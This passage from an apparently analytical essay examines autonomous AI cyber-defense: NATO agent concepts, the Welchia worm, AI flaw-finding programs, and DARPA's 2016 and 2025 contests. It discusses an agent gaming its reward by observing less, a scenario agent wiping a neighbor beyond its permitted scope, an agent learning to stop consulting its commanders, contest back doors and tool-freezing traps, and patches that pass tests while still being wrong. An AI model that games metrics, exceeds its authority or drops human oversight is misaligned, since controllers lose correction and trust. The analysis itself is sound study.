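They sketch three ways an agent could learn. It could repeat sequences of actions that ended well before, train a network to predict the value of each possible next action, or learn the reward function itself, which is the formula for what counts as a good result. They warn that learning the reward function brings risks as well as flexibility, and they leave open how far an agent should be able to alter its original goals.

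In one of Kott and colleagues' illustrations, experts give each observation a number for how strongly it indicates enemy activity, and a higher total means a worse situation. An agent that learned from this score could lower it simply by observing less, much like the defender that switched off the alarm sensor. Kott and colleagues themselves say the method isn't really workable.

An agent of this kind doesn't have to adapt during a mission. It could rely on what its developers loaded beforehand, or learn only to report on the enemy afterwards. Either choice lets people test the behavior they will get. The agent's goals and policies change during the fight only under a third option, in which it acts on what it learns as it goes.

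Kott (2023), in *Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent*, adds that an agent with no time to deliberate may have to fall back on simple "condition-action" rules. This is a problem for the argument that fast attacks require a defender that learns, because in the fastest exchanges even a learning agent might be following fixed rules.

Defending against the group's main example of an attack also takes less judgment than one might expect, because an engineer could have written each of the agents' responses as a rule months earlier. In the example, malware gets into a parked vehicle from maintenance equipment, searches for the battle management system, and changes a file there. The agents notice an unscheduled port scan (a search for ways into other systems) and then the changed file. They tell the radio system to refuse changes that lack special privileges, so the malware can't take over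 a radio channel.

Kott and colleagues also point out that most army systems have precisely defined operating parameters, which makes it feasible to record their normal behavior. A vehicle whose communications are jammed may therefore need more autonomy than an office network but less learned judgment. However, an enemy who knew a defender's fixed rules would try to get around them, and this known weakness is the best reason to want something more flexible.

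### What the group said about trust

Kott and colleagues would let the agent delete or quarantine software only on the computer where it resides, and only within rules of engagement. They want human controllers to be able to observe, direct and modify it whenever communications allow. They admit that it might still disable important software or destroy data, but argue that in war this risk has to be weighed against the death and destruction the enemy would cause if the agent did nothing. A company deciding whether to disconnect its sales database usually can't justify the risk this way.

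For armed systems, an appendix suggests that a person keep the final say over lethal decisions, or that engineers physically separate the weapons from whatever the agent controls. Another appendix, on security and trust, is mostly about whether an agent is genuine. It recommends encryption, protected keys and a chip that checks the agent's software at start-up, and it warns that a compromised agent could teach the others bad lessons. These measures help against tampering, but they establish only that the agent is the one the army installed, and that agent can still have poor judgment.

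One scenario follows an agent called Blue-17 for 28 seconds, though the times are only illustrative. Blue-17 detects signs of malware after 0.2 seconds and asks its command center what to do. After three seconds without an answer, it asks two neighboring agents. At 12 seconds it stops waiting and traps the malware in a decoy system. At 23 seconds one neighbor, Blue-23, replies, but the digital signature on its message is invalid. Blue-17 decides that Blue-23 may be compromised, quarantines it and overwrites it with a copy of itself.

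This seems to conflict with the rule that an agent may take destructive action only on its own computer. The inference is also weak. An invalid signature is a good reason to ignore a message, but the message may not have come from Blue-23. If defenders acted on this inference, an enemy could make one wipe another without using malware, by sending it a badly forged message in the other's name.

The Blue-17 scenario also mentions that it would be undesirable for the agent to learn that requests to the command center are generally fruitless and stop making them. Yet a learning agent could reasonably conclude this from experience if the radio was jammed on most missions. Asking takes time and brings no answer, so an agent rewarded for stopping malware quickly would do better not to ask. People would still want it to keep asking, because they value being in command for reasons that don't appear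 in its record of successful and unsuccessful defenses.

### Welchia

Kott and colleagues deny that their agent is a "good virus", since it would copy itself only under explicit conditions and only to friendly machines authorized to receive it. An early case shows why those limits matter. On 11 August 2003, a worm called Blaster began spreading through a flaw in Microsoft Windows, and infections peaked two days later. Later that month, another worm, Welchia, entered computers through the same flaw. It deleted any copy of Blaster it found, then tried to download and install Microsoft's patch for the flaw. Microsoft said the patching didn't always work.

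Welchia acted on computers without asking their owners. It also searched for more machines, and its copies together sent so much traffic that they disrupted the networks they were meant to protect. Welchia was a small, real version of the hunter/killer tool that Vermeer imagines, and it caused these problems without any of that tool's intelligence.

This harm didn't require a misaligned goal. Welchia had no learned behavior that could generalize wrongly, no attacker had taken control of it, and it correctly identified its target. It was written to remove a harmful program and close the security hole that program had used, which most owners would have wanted. But its author had no authority over their machines, and he either overlooked or accepted a side effect that was trivial on one computer and serious across thousands. A careful engineer could have predicted the traffic by reading the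 code, but that would have helped only if the engineer had seen it before release and been able to stop the release.

Anyone who authorizes an automatic defender therefore has problems to solve before alignment becomes an issue. The NATO group's limits on copying would address permission. Its agents would also monitor the effects of their actions, which Welchia did not do, but one agent might detect nothing wrong on its own machine while a thousand of them congested the network. A defender that learns could cause all of this harm, and more through its own judgment, and the engineer would have no complete set of instructions to read.

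### Repairing flaws before an attack

Earlier in 2003, a worm called SQL Slammer had infected most of its 75,000 victims within ten minutes, so an analyst who needs 25 minutes to approve a response would have been useless against it. But Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw six months earlier, which gave owners of vulnerable systems time to test and approve it, and many hadn't installed it. Slammer is therefore a weaker argument for pre-delegated defense than its speed suggests.

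The NATO group deliberately left out this kind of work. Its agents fight malware that is already inside a system, while the programs in DARPA's contests find and repair flaws. To show that intrusions are likely, Kott and colleagues cite a US government audit that found serious vulnerabilities in nearly all major weapons programs tested between 2012 and 2017. The audit is good evidence of danger, but also evidence that there was a great deal to repair beforehand. AI has since made finding such flaws much cheaper, and three programs show how far repairs have kept up.

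In April 2026, Anthropic began Project Glasswing, which gives selected organizations access to Claude Mythos Preview to look for flaws in important software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company and about 50 partners had found more than ten thousand flaws of high or critical severity by 22 May. It adds that progress is now limited by how fast people can verify, disclose and patch them.

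The figures for open-source software, which volunteers often maintain, show how severe that limit is. According to Anthropic's public dashboard, quoted by Openwall (2026), the company had disclosed 1,596 flaws to 281 projects by the same date and knew that 97 of the flaws had patches, including 75 of the 530 it had rated high or critical. Some maintainers asked the company to slow down because they needed more time to design repairs.

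The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, says about 6 percent of disclosed flaws have been repaired. It also says less than 1 percent of all flaws found have been repaired, but this is misleading because the ten thousand flaws found include some in partners' own software, while the 97 repairs exclude any the partners made there. Many of the reports were probably only weeks old, so we can't infer how long a typical repair takes even from the 6 percent figure.

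In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Bruce Schneier questions the findings, calling the data fishy and objecting that Anthropic asks for trust while withholding details. The security company VulnCheck found that the published record included 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them, and severity ratings that differed from the maintainers' own. Both give reason to discount the totals somewhat, but the backlog remains. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* describes plans to shift the company's support from finding flaws toward disclosing them, fixing them and deploying the repaired software.

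OpenAI's Daybreak program covers more of the repair process. According to The Hacker News (2026), its Codex Security tool describes the likely attacks on a piece of software, tests suspected flaws in an isolated environment and proposes fixes. OpenAI says that since March the tool has scanned more than 30 million changes in over 30,000 codebases, and that human reviewers have marked more than 70,000 findings as fixed. That total can't be compared with Anthropic's 97 as a measure of success, because it includes findings of any severity in software whose owners were using the tool, whereas Anthropic was reporting flaws to outsiders who might not have asked for the reports.

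"Vulnerability reports, on their own, do not protect anyone," OpenAI says in ITPro's *OpenAI expands 'Daybreak' cyber program*. In one case, its researchers found two flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. An attacker could combine them to escape a protective barrier. OpenAI reports that Google fixed the first flaw, but the second was still in coordinated disclosure, in which the finder keeps the details private while the developer prepares a fix.

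Google DeepMind's CodeMender is an agent that writes the repairs. The Hacker News (2025) reports that in its first six months it contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects, some as large as 4.5 million lines. It also rewrites code to remove whole classes of flaw. Google's example is libwebp, an image library with a flaw that attackers had used to break into iPhones without the victim clicking on anything. According to SecurityBrief UK, Google says the flaw would have been unexploitable in the parts CodeMender hardened. This counts against the premise that only a flexible defender can match a flexible attacker, because even an inventive attacker can't use a flaw that is no longer there.

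In July 2026 Google connected CodeMender to OSS-Fuzz, a free service that feeds programs large numbers of odd inputs to see what makes them crash. According to *From Finding to Fixing* (Kilian and Ingram, 2026), when OSS-Fuzz finds a crash, CodeMender looks for the cause and writes a patch. The system then checks in isolation that the program compiles, no longer crashes and still passes its functional tests. A Google engineer reviews the patch before Google proposes it to the project. Projects can opt out, and Google sends nothing to those that restrict AI-written code.

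Kilian and Ingram call the engineers' review a temporary measure for the beta phase. If Google drops it, the first people to look at a patch will be the project's maintainers, many of whom are already overwhelmed. They could still refuse a patch, but their approval is a weaker check when they have hundreds to read instead of three, and a semantically incorrect patch is the sort that a hurried reader accepts.

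The published numbers also describe repairs to code, which protect users only once installed. SQL Slammer's victims had not installed a patch that was already available. Attackers can also study a published patch to find the flaw in the old version. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) argues that defenders have limited time before attackers use AI widely and at unprecedented speed. If so, shortening the weeks and months between finding a flaw and updating the last machine is urgent, and doing so doesn't require giving an AI authority over a live network.

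Repairs can't stop every intrusion, however quickly people install them. Two of the four common routes into large organizations, phishing and misuse of valid accounts, don't depend on a software flaw. The takeovers of AISI's hardened network also show that a capable attacker can get through fairly good preparations. Nobody was responding on that network, so the takeovers don't show whether stopping the attacker would have required learned judgment or only an attentive analyst.

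### Sorting the tasks

It helps for an organization to ask which of its defensive tasks need a learning agent. The table sorts a few common problems this way as examples, but an organization would have to make its own list.

| Problem | What people can do in advance | What a fixed rule can do during an attack | What needs judgment during an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| A flaw in a web application | Repair it and test the repair | Block requests that match a known attack | Decide whether a strange request is a new attack |
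| A stolen password | Delete old accounts; require a second proof of identity | Lock an account used on two continents within an hour | Tell a careful intruder from an employee doing unusual work |
| Malware on several servers | Divide up the network; keep offline backups | Cut off a server for ten minutes | Choose which servers to give up when people depend on all of them |
| A fellow defender that may be compromised | Agree on keys and on how to replace it | Ignore messages with invalid signatures | Decide whether to shut it down |

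AI can do much of the work in the first group, and its alignment still matters there, since a model could propose a repair with a new flaw hidden in it. But a person can examine the repair, ask another expert or delay it. The danger in the second group is a bad rule, which can do a lot of damage, as Welchia shows. But engineers can read a rule and test it on a copy of the network before they switch it on.

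Many tasks in the last column can still go to a person. The analyst on shift in the timeline had 69 minutes to spare, enough to call an employee and ask whether she was really downloading the customer list. That leaves the decisions that nobody could make in advance, that no tolerable rule covers, and that nobody can make in time. These are the only decisions in which the system's judgment leads straight to action, so only they raise the alignment question in full.

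The number of such decisions depends partly on how much disruption an organization can tolerate. A hospital that has practiced working on paper for a day can let a fixed rule disconnect its records system at every serious alert. If a hospital can't work without its records, someone or something must decide, at any hour, whether a particular alert justifies disconnecting them.

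## What the 2016 Cyber Grand Challenge showed about autonomous defense

On 4 August 2016, seven computer systems competed in Las Vegas in the final of the Cyber Grand Challenge, a contest that DARPA, the US military's research agency, held to speed up the development of automatic defense. For more than eight hours, without human help, each system ran a set of programs that the other six were attacking. Each had to decide when a repair was worth the interruption it would cause, a decision a little like the hospital's. DARPA called the event the world's first all-machine hacking tournament and paid the top three teams $2 million, $1 million and $750,000 (DARPA, 2016).

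The finalists were cyber reasoning systems, programs that find and repair software flaws without human help. They are search-and-test programs of the kind described at the start. According to Computerworld, they applied preset policies for analyzing the code they found and responding to it.

### A contest built as an experiment

DARPA controlled most of what varies in a real attack. It gave each team 64 servers and cut off all access before the start, so the teams could only watch. The machines had to defend and attack 82 small network services that the organizers had commissioned for the final. The programmers who wrote these services had planted flaws in them, including one based on the flaw that SQL Slammer used. No team had seen the services before, and the machines received only the compiled programs, not the source code.

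The services ran on DECREE, an operating system DARPA made for the contest. Programs use system calls to ask an operating system for things like memory or a network connection. DECREE has only seven of these calls, compared with more than 300 in Linux, according to *Mechanical Phish* (Shoshitaishvili, Bianchi and colleagues, 2018). A machine that analyzes a program has to predict what each call will do, so a short list makes its work much easier. DECREE programs also couldn't store files. Team Shellphish, which built one of the finalists, reports in *Cyber Grand Shellphish* (2017) that many of its members thought this simplicity was the main thing that made the contest possible.

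The final had 96 rounds of at least five minutes each, usually with 15 services in play. In any round a machine could send DARPA a repaired version of a service, a filter for network traffic, or an exploit to use against a rival. DARPA's computers installed the repairs and launched the attacks. DARPA also gave every repaired program to the other six machines, which could look for flaws that the repair had missed.

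### What a patch cost

Price, Zhivich and colleagues (2018), in *House Rules*, explain the scoring, which they designed. For each service in each round, a machine earned

$$100 \times A \times S \times E.$$

Availability, $A$, ran from 0 to 1. It fell if the service failed functional tests or used noticeably more time or memory than the original. Security, $S$, was 2 if no rival broke into the service that round and 1 if any did. Evaluation, $E$, was $1 + n/6$, where $n$ was the number of rivals whose copies the machine had broken into. A break-in counted only if the exploit crashed the service in a controlled way or read four secret bytes from its memory.

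Suppose a machine's service works perfectly, nobody has broken into it, and the machine's own exploit works against three rivals. It earns $100 \times 1 \times 2 \times 1.5 = 300$ points for the round. If it installs a patch, the rules set $A$ to zero for that round, so it loses all 300 points. It gains nothing in return unless the patch later stops an attack that would have succeeded.

The table extends this to a service that stays in play for ten rounds, the guaranteed minimum. The machine has no exploit of its own, so $E$ is 1. If it patches, it loses round 3 while the patch is installed, and the patch then stops every attack. The slow patch also reduces availability to 0.9.

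| Rounds in which rivals could break in | No patch | Perfect patch | Slow patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,000 | 1,800 | 1,660 |
| The last two | 1,800 | 1,800 | 1,660 |
| All ten | 1,000 | 1,600 | 1,460 |

Even a perfect patch had to prevent two rounds of break-ins to make up for the points it lost. In the final, rivals broke into only 20 of the 82 services, so most precautionary patches could only lose points. Price and colleagues conclude that the machines would have done better to patch a service only after a successful attack on it. They had deliberately set a high points penalty for patching, because real organizations rarely tolerate downtime.

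### How Mayhem found and repaired flaws

ForAllSecure, a company founded by Carnegie Mellon University researchers, won with its system Mayhem. *The Cyber Grand Challenge and the Future of Cyber-Autonomy*, by the company's chief executive, Brumley (2018), describes how the system worked. Mayhem first translated the compiled program into a form easier to analyze, then searched it for flaws in two ways.

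Fuzzing is the method behind OSS-Fuzz. In the contest, it included keeping inputs that made a program do something new and altering them again until the program crashed. Symbolic execution treats the input as an unknown and solves the equations it must satisfy to reach a particular part of the program. Suppose a service has a flaw in how it handles long names, but reads the name only if the message starts with a 32-bit number $x$ for which $3x + 7 = 3007$. A random guess at $x$ has about a one in four billion chance of being right, but an equation solver finds 1,000 immediately. Fuzzing can then try names of different lengths to find the flaw.

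Mayhem ran fuzzing and symbolic execution side by side and passed inputs between them. Fuzzing found 67 percent of the bugs and symbolic execution found 33 percent, but fuzzing often succeeded only because symbolic execution had reached the right part of the code first. Mayhem then tried to turn each crash into a working exploit, which would prove that the flaw was real.

Mayhem defended a service by rewriting its compiled program. It could add general protections, which make many kinds of attack harder whether or not anyone has found a flaw, or a safety check at the exact location of a flaw it had found. As soon as it received a service, it began generating tests that recorded how the original program behaved. It reran these tests on each candidate patch to check whether the patch had broken or slowed anything.

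Mayhem then had to choose among the candidate patches or keep the flawed original. The team had written an expert system, a program that applies rules supplied by people, to make this choice. Brumley explains that if a patch added more than about 5 percent overhead to a service, leaving the flaw in place might be better unless someone seemed to be exploiting it. Mayhem patched only ten services, by Team Shellphish's count.

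### Xandra and Mechanical Phish

Xandra, which the company GrammaTech built with the University of Virginia, came second mainly through its defense. The team's paper, *Xandra*, reports that the system ranked first for security, second for availability and fourth for evaluation. It used 210 groups of processors to search for flaws by fuzzing, according to EEJournal's *GrammaTech’s Team TECHx Places Second in DARPA’s Cyber Grand Challenge* (2016), but it broke into only four services. Team Shellphish, a competitor, suspects that Xandra could tell when a rival was exploiting it and patched only then.

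Mechanical Phish, the machine from Team Shellphish at the University of California at Santa Barbara, was the best attacker and broke into 15 services. Its patching policy was the opposite of Mayhem's. It submitted its best available patch by a service's second round, or one round later if it had an exploit ready to use first. If the patched service then performed too badly, it restored the original and never patched that service again. The team chose this policy a few hours before the start because it assumed that rivals would exploit about 70 percent of services, as the qualifying round seemed to suggest, but the actual figure was 24 percent.

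Mechanical Phish's patches also worked less well in the final than in practice runs, where fewer than 2 percent broke a program or slowed it too much. In the final, it patched 78 services and had to withdraw the patches for 17 of them, ten because they broke the service and seven because they slowed it down. A timing bug made it submit some patches twice. Team Shellphish estimates that it lost about 17,000 points to downtime alone, more than the 15,590 by which it missed first place.

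In round 39, Mechanical Phish installed a patch on one service, and the measured performance of all its other patched services dropped sharply. The services shared a computer, and one could slow the rest. Mechanical Phish applied its rule for bad patches to each service separately, so it withdrew every patch, including the good ones. Its score fell from about 2,800 points a round to about 1,000. An engineer would probably have wondered why so many unrelated patches had failed in the same five minutes, but nobody was allowed to intervene.

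Some teams also set traps for the other machines. One team added an obvious flaw to its repaired programs that attackers could reach in their own analysis tools but not on the contest's hardware, and several rivals wasted attacks on it. Mechanical Phish's patches contained an instruction that froze a common analysis tool, and it also froze the organizers' display system during the final. Team Shellphish in turn was afraid to run its heavier analysis on rivals' patches. These tricks resemble hijacking because they interfered with a machine's behavior through the material it examined, and they worked even though the machines couldn't be persuaded with language.

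### The results

The first two columns of figures in the table and the last one come from Team Shellphish's account. The last column counts one service in one round as one loss.

| Machine | Final score | Services it broke into | Losses to rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mayhem | 270,042 | 11 | 160 |
| Xandra | 262,036 | 4 | 61 |
| Mechanical Phish | 254,452 | 15 | 68 |
| Rubeus | 251,759 | 6 | 87 |
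| Galactica | 247,534 | 9 | 104 |
| Jima | 246,437 | 2 | 189 |
| Crspy | 236,248 | 6 | 127 |

Mechanical Phish had 92 fewer losses to intrusions than Mayhem. At 100 points each, that saved it about 9,200 points, far less than it lost through downtime. A security team that counted only intrusions would have ranked Mechanical Phish above Mayhem, even though Mayhem scored higher overall.

Mayhem won although it malfunctioned for much of the final. In IEEE Spectrum's *Mayhem, the Machine That Finds Software Vulnerabilities, Then Patches Them*, Brumley recalls that it stopped submitting anything some time after round 40, and that the organizers refused the team's request to restart it. Team Shellphish dates Mayhem's last successful attack to round 49. In *the only winning move*, the blogger fuzyll (2016) used DARPA's published data to calculate what a machine that did nothing would have scored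 in each round. Mayhem's score is exactly the same as that machine's from round 71 to round 94. Adding up the round scores shows that Mayhem built its whole lead over the idle machine in the first 30 rounds.

A machine that did nothing would have finished with 258,500 points, ahead of five of the seven finalists. Team Shellphish separately estimated 255,678, which also beats those five. Both figures are approximate because nobody can know which attacks would have worked against a hypothetical machine. Team Shellphish also calculated that its own machine, Mechanical Phish, would have come second if it had never patched. It would have come first if it had patched each service only after launching its own exploit, on the theory that rivals would soon find or copy the same attack.

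Doing nothing scored well because the attackers were weak, so the result doesn't show that automatic defense is useless. All 82 services had flaws, and if rivals had exploited every one in every round, the idle machine would have earned 142,200 points. The right policy depended on how good the attackers were, which the teams had to guess beforehand. This gives only modest support for a defender that adjusts during the contest, because the policy that would have won is a fixed rule that fits in one sentence.

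Mayhem then competed against human teams at DEF CON, a hacking conference held the same week, in a tournament that had adopted the Cyber Grand Challenge's format. Mike Walker, who ran the program for DARPA, predicted that Mayhem would come last, and it did. It scored 72,047 points, while the fourteenth-placed team scored 73,368 and the winner, a Carnegie Mellon team that Brumley also advised, scored 113,555. Brumley notes that Mayhem was ahead of some human teams on two of the three days. In his view, it was better than people at precise work on a huge scale but could find only the kinds of flaw that people had programmed it to look for, while human attackers can invent new ones.

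Team Shellphish had qualified for both contests, so it used Mechanical Phish as an assistant at DEF CON. The system used its human teammates' interactions with each program as starting points for its own searches. Shoshitaishvili and colleagues report that it found more than half of the vulnerabilities the combined team identified, including some in deep parts of programs that it would not have reached alone.

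### Why nobody had to trust the machines

The contest is good evidence that automated systems can defend software against live opponents at machine speed, with no person approving each step. The analyst in the earlier timeline took 25 minutes to approve a response. In the contest, that delay would have lasted five rounds, with 15 services to watch. The contest also shows that people can grant machines this authority without settling whether the machines share their values. Three features of the contest made that possible, and a company's network shares only some of them.

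People could inspect the machines' methods. Team Shellphish could explain afterwards why its machine had withdrawn all its patches, because a person had written the rule that caused it. The explanation came too late to save any points, but the team could use it to fix the rule before another contest. A company loses this advantage if it chooses an adaptive defender instead of this sort of program.

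The machines could also take only three actions: replace a program, filter its traffic or submit an attack. DARPA limited each machine to ten attacks per round on each rival's copy of a service. At worst, a machine could break its owner's services and lose the prize. A defender on a real network might have much broader powers. Its owner can withhold some of them, but the contest's three actions alone would not be much use against an intruder with a stolen password.

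The third reason was that the contest had a referee that could check whether services still worked and whether attacks had succeeded. Each service's author had supplied a program that generated thousands of tests with known correct answers, and DARPA knew an attack had succeeded because the attacker produced the secret bytes. A company has no such referee. Some of its software has good tests, but no one can give it a list of everything its network should be doing at a given time, and attackers don't report what they have stolen. Even in the contest, the machines had trouble detecting when a rival had broken in. Team Shellphish thought the best policy would be to patch as soon as a break-in occurred, but rejected it because it didn't think its machine could detect break-ins reliably.

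DARPA's functional tests could also miss a back door, because a program with one behaves normally until somebody uses it. Several teams put back doors into their own repaired programs so that they could break into any rival that copied the repair. No rival copied one, and the back doors caused no harm. The tests could show that a repaired service still did its job, but not that it did nothing else. A company would need to know both before letting a machine install repairs that nobody had read.

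## What the AI Cyber Challenge showed about language models that repair software

DARPA ran a second contest, the AI Cyber Challenge, from 2023 to 2025 with ARPA-H, its counterpart for health research. The cyber reasoning systems had to repair real open-source software, such as the file-transfer tool curl and the network analyzer Wireshark, and could use large language models to do so. A language model can write repairs that its developers' rules don't describe, so these systems were closer to adaptive defenders than the 2016 machines were. The contest also led to a count of how often such repairs pass every test but are still wrong.

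Seven of 42 teams reached the final. *ATLANTIS* (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2025), the winning team's technical report, dates the scored round to 26 June 2025, and DARPA announced the results that August. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) had the organizers' database and all seven teams' code, and their paper, *SoK*, is the fullest account. The systems worked without human help for about 143 hours on 53 challenge projects. Each team could spend $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on language models. Up to eight projects ran at once, and the systems had six hours to check a recent change and 12 hours to check a whole codebase.

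Five projects didn't count toward the score because they lacked harnesses, the small programs that feed test inputs to the software. The other 48 contained 63 planted flaws, 40 in C code and 23 in Java. The organizers wrote most of these flaws by hand, imitating old ones, so that the models could not have seen the answers in training. This was a sensible precaution, since in a later benchmark about one in four of the agents' fixes was a memorized patch (Vaughan, 2026, *PatchBench*).

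### Points for proofs and patches

A system could earn points by submitting a proof, which was an input that made the program crash or misbehave, or a patch. In the official guide, AIxCC (2025) gives 2 points for a proof and 6 for a patch, multiplied by

$$\tau = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\text{time remaining}}{2 \times \text{total time}},$$

so an immediate submission earned full points and a last-minute one earned half. A system could also earn points by judging whether a security alert was genuine, and by correctly matching its proofs, patches and alerts to each other. The organizers then multiplied the total for each project by an accuracy factor,

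$$1 - (1 - r)^4,$$

where $r$ is the share of the system's submissions that were accurate.

Suppose a system has 12 hours, proves a flaw after three hours and patches it after six. It earns 1.75 points for the proof, 4.5 for the patch and 3.125 for matching the two, for a total of 9.375. If it also submits one wrong patch, $r$ falls to three-quarters and the factor to 0.996, which lowers its score by about 0.04 points. Nine wrong patches would lower it by about 3 points. Even a last-minute patch earned 3 points, so a single guess was worth submitting if it had a 2 percent chance of being right. That is reasonable in a contest meant to encourage experiments, but a hospital would not install a patch that had only a 2 percent chance of working.

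A patch had to survive the proofs that all the teams and the organizers produced for the same flaw. Trail of Bits' *AIxCC finals* (2025) notes that a rival's proof could therefore defeat a patch and reduce its author's accuracy. This was the only way the systems acted against each other. Unlike the 2016 machines, they didn't attack running services, and their patches caused no downtime.

The scoring formula rewarded something close to what the organizers wanted, but not exactly that, so it was a wrong objective in the sense used earlier. They used written rules and human judgment to cover the rest. Their guide forbids patches that merely hide a flaw. For example, if a program releases the same piece of memory twice, a system could stop the crash by removing every instruction that releases memory, but the program would then use more and more memory until it ran out. The organizers also admit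 in the guide that the scoring might have other loopholes, and say that exploiting them would be against the spirit of the competition. Kim and colleagues report that people assessed the patches by hand after the round.

### How many flaws the systems repaired

Published results differ mainly because the organizers changed their count of the planted flaws. At the award ceremony, Carney reported in *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge* that the systems together had found 54 of 70 planted flaws (77 percent) and patched 43 (61 percent). The organizers later determined that there had been 63 planted flaws, so the corrected version of DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) gives 86 and 68 percent for the same numbers found and patched. One sentence in that article describes the 68 percent as a share of the flaws identified, but 43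 is 68 percent of the 63 planted flaws and 80 percent of the 54 found.

The systems also found real flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18, with 11 patches, while Zhang and colleagues count 25, with 12 patches. DARPA published its count while the flaws were still being reported to the affected projects, so later confirmations probably explain most of the difference.

DARPA says the teams took 45 minutes on average to submit a patch, compared with two hours in the semifinal a year earlier. That is very fast for maintenance but too slow to stop an intruder who is already copying a database. A patch took longer than the analyst in the earlier timeline needed to approve a response, and somebody would still have had to install it.

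The other widely quoted figure is $152 per successful task. Carney counts each proof, patch, alert assessment or matched bundle as a success, so this isn't the cost of a repair. The count of successes probably includes duplicates too. The teams spent $359,000 in total, which at $152 each would mean about 2,360 successes, but Zhang and colleagues list fewer than 600 submissions, correct and incorrect, after removing duplicates. One team had sent more than 1,200 proofs of a single flaw.

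The table uses figures from Zhang and colleagues. The numbers of correct patches follow from the accuracy rates they report.

| Team | Final score | Patches counted | Correct patches | Total spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 392.8 | 37 | 31 | $103,300 |
| Trail of Bits | 219.4 | 24 | 19 | $39,600 |
| Theori | 210.7 | 63 | 20 | $31,800 |
| All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain | 153.7 | 60 | 14 | $75,400 |
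| Shellphish | 135.9 | 11 | 11 | $57,800 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 105.0 | 4 | 3 | $39,800 |
| Lacrosse | 9.6 | 3 | 1 | $7,800 |

The top three teams' costs come to between $1,600 and $3,300 per correct patch, including finding the flaw. That is cheap compared with a serious break-in, but ten to twenty times the advertised figure.

### How much freedom the teams gave their models

The top three teams disagreed about how far to trust language models. Trail of Bits, a security company, gave them the least freedom. Its system, Buttercup, divided the work into fixed steps and used a model only where older tools fell short. To repair a flaw, one agent looked for the cause, a second chose a strategy, a third wrote the patch, and a fourth examined any failures and suggested corrections. The team avoided the most expensive reasoning models because it believed mid-range ones would work if the steps were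 small enough. It still used models heavily, and reports spending $21,100 on them, more than on computing (Trail of Bits, 2025).

Theori, a security company in the United States and South Korea, let the model direct much more of the work. In its system, RoboDuck, agents looked for suspicious code, decided which suspicions to pursue and tried to trigger the flaws. Another agent wrote the patches and could ask a helper about the code. RoboDuck could also patch a flaw it could not prove. The team limited this with ordinary rules that made the system wait at least 45 minutes and let it submit such patches only if enough of its earlier ones had succeeded.

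Team Atlanta, a group from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two Korean universities, gave language models different amounts of freedom in different parts of its system, Atlantis. In some parts, the team explains, a model only helped a traditional tool, for instance by suggesting inputs for fuzzing. In others, the rest of the system treated the model's guesses as hints, so a wrong guess wasted time but did no other harm. A few agents explored the code on their own and tried to write inputs that would trigger a flaw. Atlantis could also have submitted patches without proofs, but after a long debate the team decided against it, because replaying the proof was its main way of checking a patch.

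Only about a third of Theori's counted patches were correct, and the accuracy penalty cost the company 16.3 points. Without any penalties, it would have finished ahead of Trail of Bits. Zhang and colleagues found that most of the bad submissions came in bursts on one or two projects, probably because the system did too little to filter out duplicates. That is a fault in the code around the model, so although the ranking seems to favor giving models less freedom, it doesn't show that more freedom made the model's repairs worse.

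System stability accounted for most of the gap in scores. Buttercup and RoboDuck were competitive early, then almost stopped scoring after the third and fourth of the seven phases. The most likely cause was a Wireshark project whose 47 harnesses took up about 20.9 gigabytes each, nearly a terabyte in all, which may have filled their disks. Lacrosse's central scheduler ran out of memory and never recovered. 42-b3yond-6ug found more planted flaws than any rival except Team Atlanta, but lost most of its patch points because of a bug in its code for submitting patches.

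Atlantis kept working throughout, although it silently failed on every project based on one Java library. Another flaw could have caused a much worse failure. To avoid altering the test harnesses, Atlantis skipped any file with "fuzz" in its path. Hours before the deadline, the team noticed that the organizers had put "ossfuzz" in project names in a practice run, which would have made Atlantis skip every file. The team fixed the rule and later learned that the final's projects didn't have such names.

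Zhang and colleagues estimate that a system that applied basic methods reliably would have finished in the top three. These failures are a reason for anyone who plans to rely on an automatic defender to check that it is still running, because a defender that has filled its disk can't protect anything, even if its judgment and goals are good.

### Patches that passed every test and were still wrong

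To learn what the models could do without these breakdowns, Zhang and colleagues gave all 63 planted flaws to two simpler repair agents, Claude Code, using a model from early 2025, and MultiRetrieval. MultiRetrieval is one of the patching agents in Atlantis. It searches the code, writes a patch and tries again if the patch fails. For each flaw, both agents received an input that triggered it and a report of the resulting crash. Each agent had three runs per flaw, with up to three patches per run. A patch passed if the program compiled, no longer crashed on that input and still passed its functional tests. Two experts then examined the patches that passed.

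Claude Code's patches passed the automatic checks on 53 of the 63 flaws, but the experts found that 20 were wrong, leaving 33 correct repairs. MultiRetrieval's patches passed on 57, but 26 were wrong, leaving 31. Patches that pass every automatic test but leave the flaw in place or change what the program should do are called semantically incorrect. Many of the study's researchers belonged to Team Atlanta and might have been inclined to favor their own agent, MultiRetrieval, but it had the higher error rate.

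In one kind of error, the patch removes a symptom. Some of the flaws involved a dangling pointer, which is a memory address that a program keeps after giving up the memory it refers to. If the program uses the address later, it may crash or let an attacker take control. Suppose ten parts of a program call the same function, and that function should clear the address but doesn't. The crashing input goes through one of the ten. An agent adds a line there to clear the address, and the tests pass:

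- The program compiles, because the new line is valid.
- The old input no longer causes a crash, because it takes the path the agent repaired.
- The functional tests pass, because they never set off the flaw in the first place.

If ten paths in a program lead to the same flawed function, adding a protective line to only one leaves the other nine as dangerous as before. The right repair is a similar line inside the shared function. Agents made this mistake with flaws planted in systemd, which manages services on Linux, and in the image library libexif. They made a similar mistake with files that sent a program into an endless loop. They stopped the loop after a fixed number of rounds without correcting what had made it endless.

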